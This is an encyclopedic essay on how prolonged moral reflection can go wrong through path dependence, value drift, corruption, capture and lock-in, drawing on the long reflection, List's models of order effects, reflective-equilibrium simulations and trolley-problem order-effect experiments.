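# Path dependence, drift and corruption of values during prolonged reflection

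## What prolonged reflection is for and how it can change the people who reflect

In moral philosophy, prolonged reflection means thinking about what is worth valuing for far longer than any ordinary decision allows, and acting on the answer only afterwards. One reason to do it is that people take their values from parents, neighbors and accidents of history, and would probably give some of them up if they examined them carefully. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and deeply serious about ethics but still thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. In a 2018 interview, reproduced in the collection *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill concluded that people today probably make equally deep mistakes and should give themselves time to find them.

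Reflection changes the person who reflects, whereas a surveyor who measures a field a hundred times is the same surveyor at the end. Someone who spends a hundred years reconsidering what matters comes out with different habits of attention, different friends and different standards for a good argument, and this later person is the one who judges the result to be an improvement. Their approval is weak evidence that it is one, because people whom reflection has ruined will very often be glad they reflected, just as people whom it has improved will be. This kind of approval, in which someone endorses a process using values that the same process produced, is called *self-ratification*.

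### An imagined self and a real society

The problem comes up in two settings, one hypothetical and one actual.

The hypothetical setting belongs to the theory of value, where many philosophers explain what a person should value by asking what that person would value under better conditions. *Idealizing subjectivism* is the boldest form of this idea. It holds that X is intrinsically valuable for a person A if, only if and because A would take certain attitudes towards X, such as desire or endorsement, after an idealization procedure. The procedure is a specified process of gaining information, time, discussion or mental enhancement, and the values that A holds at the end are A's idealized values. For idealizing subjectivists, "because" means that A's attitudes after the procedure make X valuable for A. They don't detect a value that X had anyway, as a thermometer detects heat, so there is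 no further fact about X's value for A that they could get wrong.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had matured together for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge.

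Yudkowsky saw that people might not recognize their wiser selves. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of an AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, different possible Freds would answer differently, and it is not obvious that today's Fred would recognize any of them. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present self. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance wish once he heard the explanation, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would therefore make it much easier for very distant selves to veto an action than to order one.

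The *long reflection* is a proposed period, perhaps of many thousands of years, in which a safe humanity works out its values before acting irreversibly. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes it the second of three steps for humanity: reach a state where the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, then achieve humanity's potential. MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years while they put off settling the stars. For a civilization that might last billions of years, he said, that is like an individual taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists estimates of the right length that range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years. It also records the main objection, which it traces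 to Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, that making humanity safe would itself require irreversible decisions about global governance, space and cognitive enhancement, the same decisions that people wanted to reflect on first. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one of several possible forms of "viatopia", his word for a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like.

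In the interview *Will MacAskill*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the worry that more time could make values worse. If moral change is a random walk and present values happen to be unusually good, he suggested, another thousand years of change might just bring them back to the average. MacAskill replied that moral change is not a random walk, since good arguments do influence what people believe. But he called their influence "a weak force", and said that the long reflection should give it more opportunity to have an effect.

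MacAskill's reply works if the forces on belief other than good reasons mostly cancel out. If they lean one way, a longer reflection also gives them more time to act. Suppose, very crudely, that a society's values sit on a line, that good reasons move them in the right direction by an amount *m* each century, and that everything else gives them an independent random push of typical size *s* each century. After *T* centuries, reasons have moved values by *mT* and the random pushes have moved them by only about *s*√*T*, so given enough time reasons have the larger effect, however small *m* is. Now add a steady push *b* each century in the wrong direction, from self-interest or the pursuit of status. That push moves values by *bT*, so waiting longer doesn't change the ratio of its effect to that of good reasons.

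### Reflective equilibrium and moral truth

Much of the literature on how people should reflect returns to one method, which is to adjust judgments about cases and general principles until they fit together. The philosopher John Rawls named the resulting state *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose a farming community in a remote valley sets out to decide what it owes to animals. Its members judge that it is wrong to beat a dog for fun and fine to slaughter a pig for food. They also hold the general principle that causing pain requires a good reason. Then they notice that pigs suffer much as dogs do and that the valley could live on grain, so their judgment about pigs seems to conflict with their principle. They can abandon the judgment, weaken the principle so that it covers only companion animals, or look for a difference between the cases that they had missed.

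The method has no rule for whether principles or feelings should change when they conflict. A community that trusts its principles will probably end up eating less pork than one that trusts its feelings about pork, and both can bring their principles and feelings into good agreement.

Suppose the people in the valley settle on the view that animal pain does not matter at all, and every judgment they make agrees with this. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on a disputed question about the nature of morality. *Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, and *anti-realists* deny this. A realist who thinks that animal pain matters can call the valley's conclusion false, just as a consistent set of beliefs about the distance to the moon can be false. This makes clear what the error would be, although it would still be hard to detect, since the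 people in the valley will not feel that they are wrong.

Anti-realists cannot appeal to this standard, but they can still correct mistakes of fact. If a villager eats fish only because she believes that fish feel nothing, and fish do feel pain, then she is making a mistake by her own standards. Once the facts are settled, an anti-realist who still objects to the valley's conclusion needs some other standard, perhaps the community's original values or rules about how reflection should proceed. People disagree about which of these tests for corruption to use.

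Realists and anti-realists will also interpret disagreement differently. If two communities reflect carefully and reach contradictory answers, a realist who thinks the question has a true answer must conclude that at least one community is mistaken. An anti-realist may say that each answer holds for the community that reached it, or that the question never had a determinate answer. MacAskill, who is sympathetic to realism, said in 2018 that he would hope that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter.

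### Path dependence, drift, corruption, capture and lock-in

Views about animals have in fact changed quickly. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, Ord recalled that in the 1950s people scarcely considered animal welfare an ethical question, whereas children now learn about it at school. MacAskill suggested to Patel that if the Industrial Revolution had happened in India rather than Western Europe, wide-scale factory farming might not exist. Changes like these can come about in very different ways, and the valley can illustrate each of them.

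Suppose the community divides into two assemblies, East and West, with the same opening values. Over the years, both hear the same evidence about animal suffering and the same argument that duties hold only between parties who can owe each other something. East hears the evidence first and builds its moral outlook around suffering, so when it later hears the argument, it treats it as a point about contracts. West hears the argument first, so it later takes the evidence as a reason for kindness, which it considers admirable but optional. East gives up meat and West does not. This is *path dependence*, in which the end point depends on the order or accidents of the process even though the starting point and the total information are the same.

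*Value drift* is gradual change in values that no one chose and that no good reason explains. It can happen without any argument. Over 150 years, most families leave the farms for the town, and their grandchildren know animals only as pets. Slaughter comes to seem disgusting to them, and after a while it seems wrong. They can give reasons if a visitor asks, but they came up with those reasons afterwards. The move could as easily have had the opposite effect, with townspeople who never see livestock ceasing to think about animals.

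Suppose livestock traders pay the assembly's experts to hide the evidence about pain, and within one season the assembly votes to drop animals from its concern. This is *corruption*, a change in values, fast or slow, that is illegitimate by a stated standard. The standard here is that nobody should deceive the reflectors. A realist who looks only at results might instead judge the change by whether the vote was right.

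*Capture* happens when an idea takes over a population's beliefs because it spreads well and deters challenges, not because it has good support. For example, a doctrine might spread through the valley that anyone who questions the equal standing of animals must have a cruel heart. Believers stop trading with doubters and refuse to marry them. Doubters stop arguing to avoid these penalties, and the next generation hears only one side. The doctrine may still be true. In *The Precipice*, Ord observes that truth is "only one contributor" to an idea's ability to spread and to stick, and that truth contributes more where people encourage rigorous debate.

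Finally there is *lock-in*. MacAskill's 2022 definition of value lock-in, which Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes, is an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. Ord's definition turns on whether key aspects of a civilization's future have become almost impossible to change. The most careful definition is that of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), and it turns on uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

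- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities here are roughly those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilizations run their course. Suppose such an observer gives the valley a 40 percent chance of ending up with full protection for animals, 35 percent for partial protection and 25 percent for none. The valley then adopts a charter and teaches its children to revere it, and the probabilities become 2, 97 and 1 percent. The charter has locked in partial protection because the children, who could amend it whenever they liked, will almost certainly never want to. Ord's definition depends on what someone is able to change, so it handles such cases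 badly, which is why Finnveden and colleagues avoid it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adopts their definition and adds that lock-in in this sense is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary. His use of "path dependence" is looser than the one in the example of East and West, and covers any effect that could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.

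### How they come apart

These terms are easy to run together, partly because most of them sound like accusations. Only "corruption" has to be one.

Values can drift without being corrupted, at least by a standard that forbids only deception and coercion. Nobody lied to or threatened the townspeople who came to find slaughter disgusting, so by that standard their change of heart was legitimate. A stricter critic may hold that only good reasons should change a person's values, and by that standard all drift is corruption. A charge of corruption is therefore unclear until the person making it says which standard they mean.

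Values can also be corrupted without drift. The traders' vote took one season, and the traders chose the result, so a community that watched only for unplanned change over generations would have missed the corruption.

Lock-in can preserve good values or bad ones. A charter that permanently forbids the torture of animals narrows the future, and so does one that permanently denies them any protection. Finnveden and colleagues think that some stability may be necessary, since a society that can never settle anything can never permanently rule out a bad lock-in. They suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

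By the definition, even a long reflection that goes well can end in lock-in. If the valley reflects well for a thousand years and slowly becomes confident of its answer, the rival answers lose almost all their probability, perhaps without any single day on which the matter closed. An observer who followed only the probabilities could not tell whether the valley had learned something about animals or a self-protecting doctrine had taken it over.

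## Path dependence: when the order of considerations decides the conclusion

East and West, the two assemblies in the valley, heard the same evidence and the same argument and ended up with different diets. To state this exactly, treat each consideration as an update, meaning a rule that takes a person's present values and returns new ones. Let *V* be the starting values and let *A* and *B* be two updates. Reflection is path dependent when

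*B*(*A*(*V*)) ≠ *A*(*B*(*V*)),

that is, when taking *A* first and *B* second gives a different result from taking *B* first and *A* second. By the end both reflectors have met both considerations, so neither can put the difference down to the other's ignorance.

Many ways of changing one's mind give the same result in any order. Someone who uses Bayes' theorem, for example, multiplies their odds by some number for each independent piece of evidence. If they start at even odds that fish feel pain, and one study triples the odds while another halves them, they finish at 3 to 2 whichever study they read first. Order can matter when the effect of a consideration depends on what the person has already accepted.

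### Three claims that cannot all be true

The simplest case needs only three claims. Suppose a woman in the valley finds each of these plausible when she thinks about it alone:

- Slaughtering pigs for food is permissible.
- Causing great pain is wrong unless somebody's survival depends on it.
- Slaughtering pigs for food causes great pain, and nobody's survival depends on it.

Any two of the three claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose she considers them one at a time and never gives up a claim she has accepted. She will accept the first two she meets and reject the last. Each claim comes last in two of the six possible orders. So, using valid logic every time, she ends up opposing slaughter in two orders, rejecting the principle about pain in two, and denying a fact about pigs in two.

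The philosopher Christian List calls her rule "priority to the past". *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, working paper; journal version 2004) points out that courts bound by precedent reason in roughly this way, as do governments that would lose credibility by breaking a commitment. The opposite rule, which always keeps the newest claim, doesn't remove the problem, because the last claim then always survives and she has to decide which earlier ones to drop.

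List's own example concerns compulsory national service. A man is inclined to believe that young people should be free to choose their plans after school, and that this freedom rules out national service. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces youth crime, and that this reduction would justify it. If he considers freedom first, he rejects national service and later denies that reducing crime would justify it. If he considers crime first, he accepts national service and later denies that young people should be free to choose. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the same model to framing effects, where a person's choice changes with the description of the options.

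List proved that, under priority to the past, one order leads a person to accept a claim and another leads them to accept its denial if and only if their initial inclinations were already inconsistent with respect to that claim. A milder kind of path dependence can affect people whose inclinations are consistent but who have not worked out everything those inclinations imply. Someone who accepts "P" and "if P then Q", but feels no pull towards Q by itself, will accept Q if it comes up last but not if it comes up first.

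A person who became fully consistent and drew every inference would be immune to order effects. This is only limited reassurance, since conflicts among values are part of why people propose long reflection, and in the model the order matters while people are resolving those conflicts.

The woman could instead wait until she has heard all three claims and then drop the one she finds least plausible. All six orders would then give the same answer, as long as the order didn't affect how plausible she found each claim. Experiments on moral judgment give some reason to think it might. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor describes one way this could happen. A person's attachment to their principles may strengthen each time they bring everything they know so far into equilibrium, so they would resist a claim more if they heard it late than if they had heard it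 at the start.

### Learning everything in a different order

Two versions of a person, say a woman called Mara, might learn the same things in different orders and end up wanting different things. Idealizing subjectivists might hope that full information would prevent this, because on most forms of their view Mara learns everything relevant during the idealization procedure, so every version of her ends up knowing the same things.

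Suppose Mara spends a year in a monastery and a year nursing her dying father. If the monastery comes first, she learns to treat fear as something a person can let go of, and she sits with her father calmly and a little remotely. If her father comes first, she finds the monks' calm cold. After both years, the two Maras may still disagree about whether detachment is worth having. Later experiences could widen the gap, because each will interpret them with the outlook she already has.

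If that can happen, "what Mara would value if she knew everything" may not describe a single set of values. In many subjects, we could choose between the routes by asking which is more likely to lead to the truth. Idealizing subjectivists can't do this, because they think there is no prior truth for a route to lead to.

If they let the present Mara pick the route, her choice may depend on what she happened to read last week. If they ask the idealized Maras, each will probably approve of the route that produced her, which is the problem of self-ratification again. They could instead ask what "a version of Mara who knows everything" would want, without specifying a route, but very different minds might fit that description equally well. Followers of David Hume should expect this difficulty, since they hold that facts alone never determine what a person should want for its own sake. If Mara's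 deepest values conflict, she will still have to choose between them even when she knows everything each choice leads to.

The Maras might nearly all reach the same conclusion, but full information does not guarantee that they would.

Philosophers debated much the same issue in the 1990s, in work on well-being. Peter Railton had proposed in *Facts and Values* (1986) that a person's good is, roughly, what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed about themselves and their circumstances. David Sobel replied in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody can compare possible lives properly without knowing what each is like from the inside, and that one mind may be unable to hold all of that knowledge. If the informed self lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. For example,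 part of growing up in a closed religious community is never having known anything else, and someone who remembers other lives cannot have that experience.

Sobel also considered a version with amnesia, in which the informed self forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This keeps earlier lives from affecting how later ones are experienced, but it is unclear why anyone should trust the judgment of a mind that has just recovered the memories of thousands of lives at once.

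Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) stresses that what people can take in depends on the kind of people they are. A timid person and a reckless one, for example, would learn different things from a year at sea. To appreciate every life, a person would need incompatible traits, and if someone rebuilt her so that she could manage it, the resulting creature's preferences might have little authority over the original person. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) argues that the order and manner in which people receive information can affect what they end up wanting, and that a full-information theory needs a non-arbitrary way to choose among the results.

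I think the theory's best reply is to stop requiring a single informed self and accept that there are many fully informed Maras, who became informed by different routes. Whatever nearly all of them want for her is good for her, and where they disagree, there may be no fact about which option is better. Ordinary concepts work like this too, since some men are bald even though nobody can say how many hairs make the difference. Hardly any version of Mara will want her father to die alone and in pain, so on this theory leaving him would still be a mistake.

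This reply saves much of the theory, but it has two problems. It still needs a standard for which routes count, since a route that a cult designed presumably should not. The theory may also give no answer to the questions that made people want to reflect, such as how much detachment is worth, because the Maras are most likely to disagree on those.

### Simulating reflective equilibrium

The arguments so far show that order could matter, and say little about how often it would. Philosophers have recently tried to find out by building computer models of reflective equilibrium. In the best-known of these, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. An agent has *commitments*, which are the sentences it accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent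 set of principles from the same pool. The model scores each combination of commitments *C* and theory *T*, given the initial commitments *C*₀, by the formula

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to one. Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness measures how much of *C*₀ the agent has kept.

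The process then runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with its initial commitments.
2. Holding the commitments fixed, it adopts the theory that gives the highest score.
3. Holding the theory fixed, it adopts the commitments that give the highest score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until neither changes anything.

The score never falls and the number of possible states is finite, so the process always stops. It doesn't always stop at the best state overall, because each step improves only half of the agent's position. In 500 runs from random starting commitments on one small set of arguments, 95 percent ended at a state with the highest possible score. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights instead, 88 percent of runs did.

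One of their examples, which uses seven sentences, shows where path dependence comes in. The first sentence implies the third, fourth and fifth and the denial of the sixth, while the second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and the denial of the fourth. An agent starts out committed to sentences three to seven. The first and second sentences would each explain a good part of these commitments, but they contradict each other. Because the two are symmetrical, the program breaks the tie at random. In the run they report, the agent first adopts the second and third sentences as its theory, then drops the third as a principle to make the theory simpler, then drops it as a commitment too, and settles. With a different random choice, it could have ended up with the first sentence instead of the second.

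In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the same model to test how common such outcomes are. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over seven sentences and paired each with two random sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 setups. He counted only endings where the score is as high as possible and the theory implies exactly the agent's commitments. Of the 13,621 setups that could reach such an ending, 10,440 (77 percent) always reached the same one. In the other 23 percent, an agent could reach two or more different equilibria from the same starting commitments and arguments, depending on how it broke ties.

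Agents with different starting points agreed much less often. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs in which each agent had only one possible ending, and the two endings matched in only 648 of them, about a quarter. The process did help on a looser test, raising the share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction from 7 percent to 31 percent. It also reduced the number of positions in a second set of simulations, where a median of 870 starting points led to only 22 equilibria. Yet in every set of arguments he examined in those simulations, each sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another.

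These numbers probably understate the role of order. As Freivogel notes, ties are the only source of path dependence in the model, because at each step the agent compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at once. This means that no consideration ever arrives before another. He also expects more ties in realistic cases, which might involve more than a hundred sentences. But exact ties come partly from scoring positions by counting sentences, and a finer measure of how strongly an agent holds each commitment could break some of them.

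People usually meet arguments one at a time. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models agents who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and each agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance for cases that differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent may move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision. The agent never reconsiders a case it has already classified.

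Ten agents who began with different principles usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. Agents who shared a starting principle, the order of the cases and a ranking of which features matter agreed far more, but even they could diverge, because small random differences in how they handled a conflict affected every later decision. Agents diverged more when they met the cases in different orders. They also diverged more when they had more intuitions, since each intuition is another possible conflict with the principle.

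Because the agents cannot reopen cases, they resemble the woman who would never go back on an accepted claim. Baumgaertner and Lassiter imposed this rule to guarantee that every agent would reach an equilibrium. A society with thousands of years to reflect could return to its early decisions, so the result applies most directly to reflectors who do not reopen settled questions. It does not show whether reopening them would lead reflectors to agree, given enough time.

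### Groups that decide one claim at a time

A person can escape List's kind of path dependence by becoming consistent, but a group may not be able to, even if every member is already consistent. Suppose the valley's assembly has three voters and three claims to decide. Let *p* be "pigs suffer as dogs do" and *q* be "the valley should stop eating pigs".

| | *p* | if *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
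| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Voter 2 thinks that pigs suffer but that this is no reason to stop eating them. Voter 3 thinks it would be a reason but that pigs don't suffer. If the assembly votes on the two premises first, it accepts both by two to one and has to give up pork, although most of its members think it shouldn't. If it votes first on whether to give up pork, it decides against it by two to one, and must then reject a premise that most members believe. If it next accepts that pigs suffer, it must deny that their suffering is a reason to stop eating them. If it instead accepts next that suffering would be a reason, it must deny that pigs suffer.

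Each of these results matches one voter's views on every proposition. Taking *q* last gives Voter 1's views, taking the conditional last gives Voter 2's, and taking *p* last gives Voter 3's. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide which voter's full set of views the assembly adopts, without changing anyone's mind.

In List's own example, the order of votes can lead a group to do something that every member opposes. Three ministers are deciding whether to increase the budgets for education, health and defense. Each minister wants to increase two of the three, and each increase has two supporters. All of them oppose raising taxes but agree that increasing all three budgets would require it. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise, approve more money for education and health, and then have to refuse defense. If they start with the budgets, all three increases pass and they must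 raise taxes.

List proved that the order of votes can decide the outcome under any method of voting claim by claim that gives members equal weight, allows them any consistent combination of views and requires a verdict on every claim. Members also gain a reason to vote against their own views. If taxes are settled first, the minister who cares most about defense can vote against a health increase she favors, to leave room in the budget for defense.

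Each way of avoiding path dependence has a drawback. The group could let one member decide everything, or it could require a large majority, which for three claims and their negations means more than two-thirds. No claim in the table gets that much support, so the assembly would decide nothing. The most attractive possibility is that the members' views happen to let them stand in a row so that, on every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. Majority voting then gives consistent results in any order, and with an odd number of members those results match the views of the person in the middle. List suggests that this could happen when people disagree along a single dimension, such as from most liberal to most conservative. The three voters can't line up in this way because they disagree about two separate things, what pigs feel and what would follow from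 it.

### When the order does no harm

Some path dependence is an ordinary part of life. If Mara had grown up two valleys away, she would love other people and another landscape, but learning this gives her no reason to love her own any less. The case of the woman deciding about slaughter is different because her conclusion is about how anyone may treat pigs, and the order in which she heard the arguments doesn't change anything about the pigs.

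Cases where two positions fit a reflector's commitments equally well are harder to judge. An anti-realist can say that either position will do. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor calls a person's values "under-defined" when slightly different versions of a reflection procedure would lead that person to confidently adopt very different values. He thinks people can knowingly accept that risk, though he worries that some will lock in such values without noticing. A moral realist can't treat tied positions as interchangeable, because two theories can be equally simple and fit someone's judgments equally well while one of them is false.

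On either view, order does damage when it leads someone to reject a fact. The woman who denies that pigs suffer, because she heard the evidence third, is mistaken by any standard she would recognize. One way to look for such errors is to have her talk with a version of herself who heard the evidence first. If she changed her mind once she saw why they differed, then the order had kept her from seeing a mistake. If both understood the whole history and neither changed her mind, the anti-realist would have a better case for calling the difference harmless, although both might also be equally stubborn.

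It also matters who chose the order. If a chairman puts *q* last because he wants the valley to give up pork, he has made the decision himself while the assembly believes it decided. That is objectionable even if the assembly could have reached the same result by chance. And a difference that would be harmless in one person's life may harm a whole civilization. Someone who chooses one of two equally good careers can often change later, and other people will take up the career they turned down. But if humanity acts irreversibly on one of two equally well-supported answers, nobody will be able to live by the other.

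## Experiments on order effects in moral judgment

To measure an order effect, psychologists give two groups of people the same moral cases in opposite orders and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the order the only systematic difference between the groups. Most of these experiments use versions of the *trolley problem*. In the Switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. Both acts kill one person to save five, but most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

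### How one case affects the next

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people several series of dilemmas. Some participants began with the act the researchers expected people to accept most readily, and others ended with it. The order affected answers in a series of only trolley cases, but had no major effect in two series that mixed different kinds of dilemma.

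Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed these data and found a pattern in the mixed series too. One series combined Switch with two medical cases, in which someone saves five dying people by killing a healthy person, either with a fatal brain scan or by taking his organs. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 among people who read Switch first and 1.5 among people who read it after the medical cases. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. Wiegmann and colleagues cite similar results from a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and others, in which 94 percent of people accepted diverting the trolley if they read Switch first, but only 78 percent did if they had just read Push. Acceptance of pushing was 48 percent in one order and 46 percent in the other.

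Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that the effect runs in one direction. Considering a case they condemn lowers people's opinion of a similar case they would otherwise accept, but considering an acceptable case does not improve their opinion of one they condemn. The team's own experiment, which placed three intermediate cases between Push and Switch, largely confirmed this. If this is right, order shifts moral conclusions systematically, and people who begin their reflection with appalling cases will tend to forbid more than those who begin with acceptable ones.

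One possible explanation for order effects is that horror at pushing a man lingers into the next case. But *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025) found order effects even in dilemmas that arouse little emotion. This favors the theory that the first case draws people's attention to part of a causal chain, such as the link from the act to the death, and they then notice the same part in the next case. When the dilemmas involved sacrificing objects instead of people, however, the effect either disappeared or was equally strong in both directions, which the theory does not yet explain.

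### Philosophers and their principles

Professional philosophers have usually met these cases many times, so they might be expected to give steadier answers. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside academia. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share of each group that rated Switch and Push the same:

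| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then condemn Switch to match. People who read Switch first tended to accept it but still condemned Push. The 91 philosophers in the last row shifted at least as much as everyone else.

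Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used two other kinds of paired case. One concerned moral luck, with a drunk driver hitting a tree in one version and a girl in the other. The other contrasted acts with omissions, such as snatching away a drowning man's life vest and failing to offer him one. Philosophers again showed order effects about as large as those in the other groups.

The result most relevant to prolonged reflection came from the end of the questionnaire, where Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether people accepted the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is a standard explanation of why it might be permissible to divert the trolley but wrong to push the man. According to Schwitzgebel (2012), 62 percent of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed it, against 46 percent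 of those who had read Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases favored the same answer as the order of the trolley cases, the split was 70 percent against 28. Among ethics PhDs it was 62 percent against 29. The order of the trolley cases had no such effect on non-philosophers, perhaps because many of them didn't see how the doctrine related to the cases.

Schwitzgebel interprets philosophical skill here as mostly skill at finding principles to justify judgments people had already made for other reasons. This would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium, in which people revise principles to fit their judgments about cases. If the order of the cases had influenced one judgment, someone good at making their views consistent would adopt a general rule to fit it, then apply that rule to cases they had not yet considered.

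### What happened when they tried again

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second study, which tested whether anything would shrink the effect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone read Switch together with either Push or a new case called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. Higher ratings on the seven-point scale now meant that the act was worse.

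People rated Switch 0.62 standard deviations worse when they read it second than when they read it first, with the average rising from 3.2 to 4.2. They rated Push and Drop slightly less bad after Switch, by 0.18 and 0.31 standard deviations respectively. The effect is therefore lopsided, as Wiegmann and colleagues argued, but it also occurs in judgments of widely condemned acts. The share of people who rated Push and Switch equally was 24 percent when Switch came first and 45 percent when it came second.

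Philosophers showed about the same effects as other academics. In one analysis the effect looked smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a modest one. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the share rating the two cases equally went from 26 percent with Switch first to 56 percent with Switch second. Among the other philosophers it went from 42 to 52 percent. The larger shift among the ethics specialists could also be chance, but it does not support the idea that specialists are steadier.

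Half the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they might respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49. Reflection made them less likely to rate the two cases equally (39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of the others), but it did not reduce the order effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the cases, had expertise on them or already held a stable opinion about them.

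The same participants also chose between responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people, and one program would certainly save 200 while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by the number of deaths, but 32 percent did when they were described by the number of lives saved. The order of the problems also had an effect, as answers to the second problem moved towards those given under the opposite wording. Philosophers were no more resistant to either effect than other academics.

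The effect on principles did not replicate. In the new study, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Switch first, and 62 percent did after reading it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The new study differed from the original in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were both tested under conditions close to the original and unfamiliar with earlier research of this kind, which is too few to rule out the earlier result. Still, the evidence that order changes judgments about cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes the principles people go on to hold.

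### Whether the shift is irrational

Moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. As McDonald and colleagues (2021) explain, intuitionists often rely on the claim that the process behind these judgments is reliable, and critics cite order effects as evidence that it isn't.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that this argument fails to distinguish two kinds of effect. In an *updating effect*, people judge a case differently because they have already considered another one. They may have learned something from the first case, as when a person who sees in Push what it means to kill one man for the sake of five notices the same thing in Switch. A *genuine ordering effect* is a difference due to order that remains after everyone has seen all the cases. Most experiments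 record people's answers after each case, so they mainly measure updating, which Horne and Livengood do not think is evidence of unreliability by itself. Evidence for genuine ordering effects in philosophical judgment is weaker. If those effects were enough to discredit a judgment, they would also discredit perception, memory and testimony, which show them too.

There is a formal reason for caution as well. The Bayesian in the earlier example, who reached the same odds about fish whichever study she read first, was certain of what each study had found. *Jeffrey conditionalization* extends Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. If an experience changes someone's confidence in a piece of evidence *e*, their new confidence in a claim *p* is

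P_new(*p*) = P_old(*p* given *e*) × P_new(*e*) + P_old(*p* given not-*e*) × P_new(not-*e*).

Suppose a woman gets two glimpses of a fish in murky water. One leaves her 80 percent confident that it flinched, and the other leaves her 30 percent confident. She ends at whichever figure came last, and her confidence that fish feel pain rises or falls with it. Arguably, the second glimpse would not have the same effect on her if she remembered the first. But the two orders would then give her different evidence, so a difference in her conclusion need not be a mistake.

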